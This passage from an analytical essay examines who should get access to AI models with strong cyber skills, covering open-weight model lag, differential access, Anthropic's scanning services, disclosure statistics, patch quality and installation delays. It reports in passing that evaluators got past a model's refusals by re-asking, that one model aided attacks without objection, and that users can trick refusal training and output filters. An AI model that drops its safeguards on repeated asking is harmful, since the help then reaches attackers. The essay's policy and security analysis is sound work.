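| Noticed a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |

The gap is as wide for incident response, where 21% of micro businesses and 76% of large ones have a formal plan. Among micro businesses, 43% use two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, compared with 90% of large ones. The survey reached only 155 large businesses, so the 76% figure could be off by about seven percentage points either way, but that is small beside the 55-point gap.

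The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Larger firms may attract more attacks, but they also have more people looking for them, and the survey counts only breaches that a business noticed and was willing to report. A small firm without monitoring may have had an intruder for months and reported no breach.

These figures support the claim that protection is unevenly spread, but give less support to the claim that what small firms lack is a frontier model. Only 34% of all businesses have a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, while Haigh now asks for flaws to be fixed within hours. At micro businesses, only 3% of the people responsible for security had a specific IT job, and one proprietor had asked the grandchildren for advice. At the end of 2025, only 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it for any purpose. Many small firms would not use a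 tool like Mythos 5 even if Anthropic gave it to them, so wider access would have to reach them through their suppliers or through products that need no expertise.

The attacks that businesses notice also look fairly ordinary. Among those that had any breach or attack, 51% had experienced only phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving something away). Phishing exploits an organisation's own staff, so the defence against it is largely private, but staff training and two-factor authentication provide much of that defence. Haigh said that none of his advice was new and that the necessary tools already exist. The median cost of a business's most disruptive breach was £0, though one in 20 put it at £4,000 or more.

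All of this describes the months before Mythos Preview. Haigh thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. If models can break into such a network for a few hundred dollars, criminals could afford to attack firms that were never worth a skilled attacker's time. The median cost of £0 in 2025 would then be a poor guide to what small firms need.

### Attackers get access too

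Wroe compares Zuckerberg's position to the saying that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. Strategists struggled to keep nuclear deterrence stable between two main players, he writes, and open access to the strongest AI would create 8.3 billion. Even if the good majority eventually prevailed, the period before that could be very destructive. He also notes that Zuckerberg exempts biological threats from his balance of power, and asks why the approach should be trusted for cyberattacks if it fails for the most dangerous case. Wroe wants elected governments, rather than a few companies, to control access, with wider distribution as safety allows.

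The usual reply is that attackers will soon have comparable tools whatever Anthropic or OpenAI do. R Street cites tests by Aisle, which sells vulnerability repair, in which all eight cheap open models detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But Aisle gave the models the relevant code, and much of the difficulty is finding that code in a whole operating system. Aisle also has a commercial interest in concluding that buyers don't need a restricted model.

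AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is better evidence. AISI gave open and closed models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on attacks against simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Then it looked for the older closed model that each open model matched.

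| Open model | Closed model it matched on short tasks | Closed model it matched on the 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | None: it fell below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI estimates from these results that open models trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Open models are also cheaper to misuse. One full attempt on the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek occasionally refused, but AISI got around this by asking again.

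The estimate covers cyber skills only. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so it does not show the lag for attacks on an organisation that is watching. AISI tested few such networks and trusts the short tasks more. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The most important limitation is that every match in the table is with a model older than Mythos Preview. AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will reproduce the unusually large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A lag of 4 to 7 months would have put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, but that date depends on open models reproducing its jump.

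Later tests are mixed. In July AISI and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a benchmark built from 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. The benchmark gives the model a known flaw and measures whether it can build an exploit, so it doesn't test whether the model can find flaws (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but came well behind the leading US models, and it helped with attacks without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, compared the newer GLM-5.3 with closed models and found a lag of six to seven months, at the long end of AISI's range.

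The lag is a good argument against restricting a tool for years. Once attackers can download a model as strong as the restricted one, refusing it to a hospital leaves the hospital less protected and prevents little misuse. But the lag is a poor argument for giving everybody the tool on the first day, because advocates of concentrated holding are asking for a few months' head start. The two sides disagree mainly about the organisations outside the programme, which remain exposed during those months and may attract attackers who find the selected organisations too well defended.

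Most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. That may partly be because misuse of closed models is easier to detect. Anthropic and OpenAI can observe what people do with their models and publish reports about it, while nobody sees what a criminal does with a downloaded model on a private computer. This difference favours OpenAI's way of widening access over Zuckerberg's, because a company that runs the model itself can spot someone posing as a defender and close the account.

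## The case for matching access to the kind of defence

The case for limiting defensive AI to a few holders is strongest for flaws in code that everyone shares, while the case for wide access is strongest for problems like a hospital's badly configured server. Some people conclude that access should be decided job by job, with the most dangerous work left to a few holders and the rest spread as widely as possible.

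### Differential access

Differential access means shaping who can use AI systems with advanced cyber skills so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. A June 2025 framework for AI developers, published ten months before Project Glasswing, worked out the idea in detail. It criticised developers for usually asking how attackers might misuse a skill without asking whether important defenders could use it safely, and it distinguished three approaches to differential access.

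| Approach | Suits | Who gets the tool | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk skills | Anyone, with extra help for chosen defenders | Attackers can use it too |
| Manage access | Medium- and higher-risk skills | Vetted users, in tiers | Vetting is complex and can be slow |
| Deny by default | Skills that would give a small criminal group the abilities of a state | A select few defenders | Other defenders fall behind attackers who get similar tools elsewhere |

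A developer chooses among these approaches by judging the model and the defenders. It tests the model's cyber skills on AISI's scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the level of a well-resourced state) and bases its decision on the highest score. It then rates defenders on maturity, which is how secure an organisation is and how well it can adopt AI, and criticality, which is how much other people depend on the organisation.

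Makers of operating systems and large cloud companies rate highly on both, so they come first, along with critical organisations that need help to use the tool, such as water and energy companies. Independent security researchers come next. They can adopt new tools quickly, but they are numerous and hard to oversee, so they would probably be among the first to lose access if a model's skills improved sharply. The proposal would also match the skill to the job, for example by giving intrusion detection to incident-response firms and flaw-finding to software developers.

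Criticality is not quite the same as producing shared defences, as the water companies in Project Glasswing show. The framework favours suppliers whose security work benefits others, but it treats this as part of criticality rather than as a separate criterion.

One of its examples, from the energy industry, shows how the judgments combine. A developer has a model that can learn a network's normal traffic and flag anything unusual, list the connected devices and spot risky settings. The developer decides to promote access. Pipeline and grid operators run critical infrastructure, but giving them the model would achieve little because much of their control equipment is decades old, security rules require extensive paperwork, and few of them have AI specialists. The developer therefore gives early access and higher usage limits to the security suppliers and startups that serve the operators.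 Governments set up test sites that imitate industrial systems, where suppliers can try their products before operators rely on them. Since the risk is modest, light identity checks are enough.

The researchers suggested starting with risky settings because attackers so often exploit them. They reviewed five attacks or campaigns against infrastructure. In three, the attackers relied on bad settings and used no major software flaw. One of these was the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company that had not required a second proof of identity for remote logins. The other two involved mostly bad settings, but also software flaws. Five chosen examples can't show how common this is, but repairs to shared code would not have fixed the bad settings in any of them.

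Developers have since set up arrangements much like those in the framework, though they may have arrived at them independently. Project Glasswing resembles the framework's proposed coalition of major software and security companies. The researchers also suggested a standard head start of 90 days for such companies. Glasswing's first members had 63 days before Anthropic released Fable 5, and the blocks on Fable 5's cyber skills preserved much of their advantage afterwards. OpenAI's verified access and Anthropic's three tiers follow the same logic as a proposal to let authorised researchers make requests that a model refuses from everybody else. Anthropic has also promoted access to less dangerous tools. In May 2026 it offered qualifying customers' security teams the instructions and scanning software that its partners had used with Mythos Preview, for use with its public models.

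### Sharing the output and restricting the tool

For the most dangerous models, the 2025 framework includes an option that gives hardly anyone outside the developer access to the model. The developer, or a government, runs the model and attacks willing customers' systems as a hostile state would, then tells them which weaknesses it found. Human specialists are scarce and can need weeks or months for such an exercise, so using a model could make it available to far more organisations. But the operator would need access to customers' sensitive systems, and customers might fear that an intelligence agency would keep the flaws secret for its own use. A developer that had to recover its costs might also charge more than the organisations that most need the service could pay.

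Anthropic applied the same idea to everyday security work in August 2026, when it began to share Mythos 5's output without giving direct access to the model. Its own scanning product, Claude Security, is one example. Help Net Security's *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (2026) describes a version from October. The product scans all of a customer's connected code once, then rescans changes according to their risk. It marks a flaw as fixed when a repair arrives and reopens it if the flaw returns. Customers can also describe how they use the code and which risks matter to them, which supplies some of the local knowledge an outsider lacks. They do not need to pass Anthropic's vetting programme, even though Mythos is among the models the product uses to scan.

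This option changes the earlier illustration, in which extending the tool from 20 holders to all 1,000 organisations prevented another 1,960 intrusions a year. Suppose a service built on the tool works half as well as holding the tool, because the supplier knows less about each network. The 20 holders could then prevent 980 of those intrusions by serving everyone else, and direct access would prevent only 980 more. Society should therefore accept only half as much added misuse in return for direct access. The figure of one half is invented, and each holder would have to serve 49 other organisations, but any useful service weakens the case for direct access, and a better service weakens it more.

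Someone other than the developer can run the scans. The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, has organised scanning for them. Its security team first checked a threat model for each project, which describes what an attacker could reach and which behaviour the project intends. According to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, scans that used a checked threat model cost about a fifth less, because the AI didn't spend effort rediscovering deliberate design decisions. Maintainers also had fewer irrelevant findings to read.

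### Two free scanning services

Free scanning of open-source code is older than capable language models. Google's OSS-Fuzz has been available since 2016, according to Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*. It relies on fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered or malformed inputs to see whether it fails.

A maintainer or volunteer first writes a small test program that passes inputs to one part of the project's code. Once Google has accepted the project, Google's servers build the current version and run the test program repeatedly, varying the inputs to reach more of the code. If the code crashes, the service sends the maintainers a private report with the input that caused the crash. After they repair the code, the service tries the same input again and closes the report if the code no longer crashes. The report normally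 becomes public after the repair, or after 90 days if nobody has repaired the flaw.

Anthropic modelled OSS Scanner on this service and launched it on 8 October 2026. The main technical difference, according to KIberblick's *OSS Scanner* (2026), is that language models do the searching instead of fuzzers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describe the process:

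1. A project's core maintainers apply through a public code repository. Anthropic judges each case, favouring established projects that many others depend on or that handle input from strangers. New projects usually don't qualify.
2. Anthropic's strongest models, including Claude Mythos, scan the code. The maintainers receive reports by email that explain each suspected flaw, how to reproduce it and, where possible, how to fix it.
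3. The maintainers check the reports and decide what to repair. They can also tell Anthropic what to test, which inputs could come from an attacker and how to rate severity.
4. Later scans look for new flaws and for old ones that earlier scans missed. Their frequency depends on demand and on how widely people use the project.
5. The maintainers can pause the reports, or leave and receive only reports that a person has reviewed.

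By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source code, but its reviewers had checked only about 6,000. It therefore offered maintainers a faster route, OSS Scanner, which sends out reports that nobody at Anthropic has reviewed. Penetration testers, who attack systems with their owners' permission, checked 97 findings that an early version had rated high or critical. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 genuine but already known or duplicated, and one invalid. That is a very good result, although the sample left out less severe findings and Infosecurity Magazine reported a much worse experience at cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

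KIberblick objects that skipping the review solves Anthropic's problem, but whether it helps the maintainers depends on how much time they have. Anthropic largely concedes this, since it built the service for projects that can already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws.

OSS-Fuzz doesn't need to restrict its tool because anyone can download the fuzzers it uses. Google mainly contributes computing power and upkeep. OSS Scanner gives maintainers the results of a model that many of them couldn't run without restrictions. In both cases, users of the scanned software get the same protection by installing the repaired version.

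### Sorting defences by benefit and harm

Most defences can be sorted by whether they benefit people who don't have the tool and by how much harm the tool could do in the wrong hands. Each cell of the table gives a concrete defence and who advocates of matched access think should hold it.

| | Benefit reaches people without the tool | Benefit stays with the tool's user |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower harm** | Closing off unneeded code in OpenSSH: open to anyone, with free help for maintainers | Checking a hospital's own logs and settings: as many holders as possible |
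| **Higher harm** | Finding and proving unknown flaws in a library such as wolfSSL: a few holders, who share the repairs | Rehearsing a full attack on a company's own network: a few vetted testers, who sell the results as a service |

OpenSSH is a program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Claude found that strangers could reach about 4,500 lines of its experimental code before logging in, even if an administrator had switched off the feature. Anthropic and the maintainers moved the checks earlier, and version 10.6 exposed about a fifth less code to strangers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026). Nobody had to find a flaw in that code first, and Anthropic said findings of this type were not immediately exploitable on their own. There is little reason to limit this work to a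 few holders, although they could do it for everyone.

The same project shows that "lower harm" still means some harm. Claude also found 94 combinations of settings, across 25 open-source projects, that silently switched off a security control. In one program, two settings that had conflicted for 21 years made a server accept connections from anyone, although its administrator had configured it to require certificates. These combinations would be useful to an attacker until administrators corrected their settings.

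The hospital and the wolfSSL library are the easy cases, because the benefits and harms of access support the same rule in each. Wide access suits the hospital, which gains only if it or its supplier can run the tool, and a tool that reads logs gives a criminal little help. Access can be narrower for wolfSSL, because a few searchers can supply the repair and someone with the skill to find the flaw can also use it to forge a bank's certificate.

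Deciding who should have access to attack rehearsal is hard because a company that can't rehearse gets no benefit from somebody else's rehearsal, but the tool is an automated intruder. One compromise is for vetted testers to run the tool and sell the results as a service, though this works least well where testers are scarce. The attacks on AISI's Zero Energy network were cheap, so computing costs alone would not stop a small firm from rehearsing, but the number of testers the developer had vetted would limit access.

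A defence can also move to a different cell as open models catch up with restricted ones. The 2025 framework allows for this, since developers may prefer to promote access once open models match their own.

### When one model does every job

One general model can do all four jobs that the table assigns to separate tools. Anthropic listed writing patches, checking software before release, mock attacks, intrusion detection and rewriting old programs in safer languages among the uses of models like Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after somebody took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Spotting suspicious payments is among the least harmful kinds of defensive work, yet the bank had the model only because it was a Glasswing partner. A weaker public model might have caught the fraud too.

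The 2025 framework has the same problem. If a model scores 2 for detecting intruders and 5 for writing exploits, the developer treats it as a 5, so the rules for exploits also determine who gets help with detection.

Advocates of matched access can reply that a developer can sort the tasks a model will do, the services built on it and the safeguards around it, rather than the models themselves. Anthropic's October test supports this, because the number of attacks the same model completed depended heavily on the user's tier. OSS Scanner is probably the best example of a sorted service, since it sends reports on a project only to that project's maintainers.

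The reply is weaker when the useful part of a result is also the dangerous part. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Help Net Security that a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done for an engineer", who can verify it right away. If a service leaves out the exploit, its customers have more checking to do. If it includes the exploit, anyone who breaks into a maintainer's email gets a working attack.

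A service must also verify whose code it is scanning. Claude Security connects to a customer's code through an app or an access token, which proves that the customer can open the files but not that the customer wrote them. Someone could copy a popular open-source library into a private project and ask for a scan. Anthropic could look for such copies, but most companies' software contains open-source libraries, so banning them outright would block honest customers too.

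Narrow services suit routine work better than emergencies. Staff can't predict what they will need to ask during an intrusion, and they may need to know exactly how an exploit works. A safeguard that blocks such questions from attackers also blocks them from staff. The developer can relax the safeguard for people it has verified, but then it is again choosing who gets access. It also has to monitor how they use the model, and their requests may reveal customer data or the layout of their defences. Encryption methods that let a developer analyse usage without reading the content might ease this conflict between monitoring and confidentiality.

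Safeguards can also fail. The 2025 framework notes that users can trick both a model trained to refuse and a filter that screens its answers. It suggests training a smaller model to copy only the defensive skills, or disrupting the unwanted skills inside the original, but calls for more evidence that either method would leave the model useful. Both methods look better suited to removing knowledge of biology from a security tool than to separating attack from defence, because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the finder repairs or exploits it.

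This sorting works only if the developer runs the model on computers it controls. A criminal with a downloaded model faces no tiers or filters, and may find the same flaws. From January 2027, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 90 after reporting a serious flaw confirmed by its reviewers before publishing it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Its reason is that a bug one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another. The new deadlines do not cover unreviewed findings, including those from OSS Scanner. Maintainers who receive such a finding have no fixed deadline, but an attacker who finds the same flaw could exploit it before they fix it.

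## How far shared defences reach

A few holders of defensive AI can protect everyone only if their repairs reach everyone who uses the code. Several groups have to act before that happens, and most of them don't hold the AI.

Mythos Preview found the certificate flaw in the wolfSSL library, for example, but a person still had to confirm it and report it privately to wolfSSL's maintainers, who had to write the fix. The maker of a router that contains wolfSSL then has to build the repaired library into a new version of the router's software, and the owner remains as exposed as before until they install that version.

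The table lists these steps beside the counts from Anthropic's public dashboard of flaws its models have found in open-source code, last updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| Step | Who must act | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Whoever runs the AI | 37,966 possible flaws |
| Validation | Specialists who reproduce the flaw | 6,376 reviewed, 6,009 of them real |
| Report | The finder | 5,087 sent to maintainers |
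| Upstream fix | The project's maintainers | 629 patched |
| Downstream release | Maintainers of older versions, and makers of products that contain the code | No count |
| Installation | Each user, or an automatic updater | No count |

A handful of organisations can do the first three steps for the whole world. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to help with validation. From the upstream fix onwards, the organisations that hold the AI depend on other people unless they maintain the code themselves.

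Anthropic sends some reports to maintainers without an outside check, so the rows don't form a strict funnel. By November, 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers after a firm's review and 3,225 had gone without one.

### Project Glasswing's counts, May to November

By May 2026, Anthropic's models had found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects, and Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 (28%) of those 6,202 and confirmed 1,094 (62% of those assessed) as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 flaws that it counted as high or critical, and maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of them. Of the 530, 175 had only the model's own rating, so not all of them are among the 1,094 that reviewers confirmed.

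Those figures leave out less severe flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, preserves the dashboard's 22 May totals for all severities, so they can be compared like for like with November's.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
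| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports that maintainers had patched doubled, but the number of unpatched reports tripled. Over those 23 weeks Anthropic sent about 150 reports a week and maintainers patched about 23. Some of the unpatched reports are wrong or describe trivial bugs, so the backlog overstates the danger.

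In May Anthropic said that many reports were still early in the 90 days it normally gives maintainers. By November that period had ended for every report sent by May, but more than two thirds of the 5,087 reports went out after May.

By November, Anthropic had reported only 13% of the 37,966 possible flaws to maintainers. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but fewer than a third as many reports had gone out by that route. Some of the confirmed flaws were already known, but Anthropic also says it lacks the capacity to report many of the others.

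### Why the ledger shows so few fixes

Anthropic also publishes a ledger that lists its findings one by one, and it shows fewer fixes than the dashboard. In June VulnCheck found 27 fixes in the ledger, when the dashboard had already shown 97 patches. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who follows the project, compared 202 with 421 in September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). In November he found 217 ledger entries marked as fixed, against 629 patches on the dashboard. Between September and November the dashboard gained 208 patches and the ledger gained 15 fixes.

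Secrecy probably explains much of the gap, although Anthropic doesn't say so outright. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a finding starts in the ledger as a hash, a string of characters that lets people check later that Anthropic hasn't altered the details. Anthropic reveals the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure window closes, which under its usual policy is about 45 days after a patch, so that users have time to install it. A flaw that maintainers patched in October could therefore still look unfixed in the ledger in November. Anthropic also updates the ledger in batches, weeks apart.

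Even 629 may be too low, because some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to use Claude to look for the patch. But the dashboard counts a patch once it is added to the project's code, whether or not anybody has installed it.

The 217 ledger fixes are 0.6% of all possible flaws, and the 629 patches are 1.7%. But nobody has checked most of those possible flaws, and maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. Measured against reports sent, the share is 12%, which is the fairest figure for judging maintainers but still low.

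### VulnCheck's criticism and cURL's experience

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is Garrity's harshest assessment. He attributes 442 CVEs (entries in the common public register of software vulnerabilities) to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026. He knows of only two that attackers have used.

The first number is a fair correction to the launch publicity, though it counts only the flaws Anthropic found, not those its partners found in their own products. The second is harder to interpret. It may be low because attackers have little use for these flaws, as Garrity suspects, or because shared defence worked and the flaws were fixed before attackers could use them.

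Garrity also points to duplicates in the ledger, which rose from two in September to more than 1,650 in November. He takes this as a sign that other people find the flaws while Anthropic withholds them. But the ledger uses "duplicate" for a bug that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, which suggests that Anthropic was finding the same bugs more than once. Anthropic marks a finding as withdrawn if it repeats an issue already known elsewhere, and the ledger had 419 entries withdrawn for all reasons. Garrity has better evidence in his September count of 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

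His strongest point concerns the quality of the reports. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real. The results were much worse at cURL, the data-transfer tool, which enrolled in OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service, at the end of October. *curl on OSS-Scanner* dates the first email to 5 November, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that cURL's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports by the next day. Of the 34 whose status was public, cURL had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six, all of low severity, and not yet decided on nine. It had rejected 76% of the 25 it had decided.

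Both rates can be right because they measure different things. OSS Scanner's reports go out unreviewed, and Anthropic counts a finding as real if the bug exists, even when the maintainers already know about it or don't consider it a security problem. Severity ratings differ too. In September, among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

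cURL is one small sample, from a project that people have searched for years. wolfSSL confirmed 97% of its reports, according to the November 2026 survey by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, who work at the US standards agency NIST and two universities. Stenberg himself wrote in October that cURL was receiving many high-quality reports, though he mostly saw low and medium severity. Still, a maintainer must spend time on every report, including the wrong ones, and Garrity is right that OSS Scanner moves this work from Anthropic's reviewers to volunteers.

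### Maintainers' time

In November, Anthropic still called human review the step that limits how many flaws it can report. According to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, its policy is not to send many findings to one project without first trying to agree on a pace the maintainers can sustain.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* turns the problem into a formula. The cost of one accepted repair is

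(G + V + R + T) / (N·π)

where G is the cost of generating N possible flaws and V the cost of validating them. R is the cost of preparing patches and tests, T is the cost of reviewing and shipping the repairs, and π is the share of the possible flaws that are real.

Cheaper searching can do little to lower the cost of repairing flaws. As an invented example, suppose a model finds 100 possible flaws at $10 each, and half of them are real. A specialist paid $100 an hour needs an hour to check each one and five more hours to repair each real flaw and ship the fix. The total is $1,000 + $10,000 + $25,000 = $36,000, or $720 for each of the 50 repairs. If the search were free, each repair would still cost $700. If the search still cost $10 per possible flaw but better AI-written patches cut the five hours to two, each repair would cost $420. Many maintainers are volunteers, so in practice most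 of this work is unpaid and done in their free time.

Lbath and colleagues compared how often code owners fix the problems that outsiders report. The way a report reaches the owners seems to matter a good deal.

| Programme | Reports | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero (Google), 2019–2021, curated | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep (Google), curated | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, curated | 62 | 36 | 58% |
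| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| syzbot, within 90 days, bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet, bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after a firm's review, bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly, bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Owners fix 58% to 94% of the reports from curated programmes, which send a few carefully prepared ones, but only 5% to 26% of bulk reports. Syzbot, an automated tester for the Linux kernel, had the same low rate before anyone used language models to find flaws, so the models didn't create the problem. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free testing service, sends huge numbers of reports and still has a high fix rate, which the survey attributes to its being part of the owners' normal workflow.

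The programmes differ in their targets and in the severity and age of their reports, so how reports arrive can't explain all of the difference in their fix rates. Anthropic's reviewed reports led to 464 fixes and Big Sleep's to 82, so users of open-source code may have gained more from Anthropic's programme despite its lower rate. But the extra fixes came with thousands of unfixed reports, each of which took up somebody's attention or may do so later.

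The survey found better results where the finder owns the code. After scanning their own products, three vendors shipped many times more fixes than before. From January to October 2026, vendors and projects issued 2.8 times as many CVEs for their own software as a year earlier, while outside issuers such as researchers issued 1.6 times as many. This favours giving the tool to the people who can write the repair, and weakens the idea that a few outside experts can do the job. Vendors of widely used products are still a fairly small group, so the finding is compatible with quite narrow access.

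Finding more flaws has not yet slowed repairs. The Zero Day Initiative passes researchers' reports to vendors and gives them 120 days to fix each flaw. Its median time from report to release has been between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but the data cover only six weeks and 28 cases. All these medians exclude flaws that were never fixed.

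### Repairs that don't hold

A patch can also fail to remove the flaw. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, October 2026) tested this against an attacker who adapts, using five programs with flaws whose solutions were not public. An AI defender changed the code, and an AI attacker then read the change and tried to break in again. The defender won a round only if the program still built, still did its job and resisted the attack.

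The defender submitted new code in 117 rounds, and the attacker won 115 of them. This is less bad than it sounds, because a repair that broke the program also counted as a win for the attacker. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail, so nobody knows how many of the 115 patches the attacker got past. The rounds also continued the same sessions, so they aren't independent trials.

A second test is easier to interpret. After a change stopped the original exploit, the researchers tried other exploits against the same code, and at least one worked in 92 of 524 cases, or 18%. Some of these cases were drafts that the defender was still working on. Even so, a developer who only checks that the reported exploit no longer works will sometimes miss others that do.

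The models were also often better at attack than repair. Of 209 publicly known flaws, GPT-5.5 successfully attacked 201 and repaired 178, while Claude Opus 4.7 successfully attacked 167 and repaired 120. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more flaws than it successfully attacked, 175 against 161, but that difference was statistically inconclusive.

Other evidence is more encouraging. The survey by Lbath and colleagues cites an older study of 4,080 security fixes, in which about 7% failed to remove the flaw completely. It also reports that OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair service for partners, had to undo only 0.53% of its fixes. That figure comes from OpenAI itself and leaves out bad fixes that nobody has noticed. The experiment suggests that people who write repairs need access to a model that can attack those repairs, or at least somebody willing to run one for them.

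### Fixes that miss the released version

Open-source developers usually work on a main copy of the code, called the main branch, and periodically release numbered versions. Many users stay on older versions, so projects keep separate branches for them. *Understanding the Practice of Security Patch Management across Multiple Branches* (2022) describes how developers copy security patches to each branch and release repaired versions at intervals. Copying a fix to an older version is called backporting.

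Maintainers sometimes forget to include a security fix in a release. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, searched for fixes that were on a project's main branch but missing from its latest release. In a podcast interview, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he gave a rough figure of thousands of such gaps, without a breakdown by severity. In most cases the maintainers knew they were fixing a vulnerability, and their notes often cited the public advisory's number, so the gaps were easy for him to find and would be for an attacker too.

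Nisimi blames how small projects work. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, so someone has to decide by hand where each fix should go. Some projects set up automatic labels for this and then never use them. AI looks useful here, since Lbath and colleagues report that Linux maintainers accepted all the backports one AI agent submitted. A few people could also find the missing fixes for everyone.

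A finished fix may also wait for a release. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that cURL would ship its next version a few weeks early, on 14 October, because of one significant flaw. The release would also include fixes for 21 less serious flaws, which would otherwise have waited for the original date.

Other projects then need to learn that the new version exists. GitHub, which hosts the code of a great many projects, reviews security advisories and uses the reviewed ones to alert projects that depend on the affected software. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, counted 10,492 reviewed advisories published in 2026 by 23 September, compared with fewer than 3,700 a year from 2023 to 2025. In a recent group, the review came an average of 19 days after publication, down from 35 days in earlier years despite the extra volume.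 A few very slow cases can raise an average, however.

### How long users take to install

Researchers have measured installation in several ways, and most of the results are poor.

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable computers with silent automatic updates | Half patched in 27 days |
| Vulnerable computers with manual updates | Half patched in 41 days |
| Office software and similar programs in large organisations | Can take over six months to reach 90% of machines |
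| Flaws known to be under attack, 2025 | Organisations had fully dealt with 26% |
| Organisations still exposed to Log4Shell, 2026 | 46% |

The first four results come from studies that Lbath and colleagues cite, the fourth of them by the telecoms company Verizon, and the last comes from Orca Security. Log4Shell is a flaw in a logging library for the Java programming language that became public in December 2021, so these organisations had had more than four years to deal with it. *Orca Security flags AI secrets & supply chain gaps* (Williams, 2026) gives the sample as 1,079 organisations in the United States and Europe. Orca sells security products, and it presumably counts an organisation with one forgotten vulnerable program as exposed, just like one that never patched. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that, according to the ratings agency Moody's, exploited vulnerabilities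 typically take three months to patch.

The first two rows give a rough estimate of how many machines are still vulnerable when an attack begins. If a constant share of the remaining users install the patch each day, and half of all users have installed it after h days, the share still vulnerable after t days is 2^(−t/h). Five days after a patch, 88% of machines with silent updates and 92% of those with manual updates would still be vulnerable. Silent updates therefore make little difference in the first week, though they help a great deal over a few months.

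Installing every update immediately is also risky, because attackers sometimes plant malicious code in new releases. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* warns that updating within a day can make an application less secure overall. Half of the organisations Datadog studied used at least one outside library within a day of its release. Waiting briefly gives others time to notice a malicious release, but it also delays real fixes.

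None of these remedies requires giving users a tool that can attack. According to the survey, projects accepted 65% of automatic security updates to the components they depend on, and only 3% broke the software. A holder of defensive AI might test updates faster, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurements of that.

### How attackers use published fixes

A patch shows where the flaw was, because anyone can compare the code before and after. In the spring, Mythos Preview built exploits for browser engines from public patches within hours. By October, Epoch AI had shown that GLM-5.3, an open model, could attack six releases of Firefox using only what was public when each release came out.

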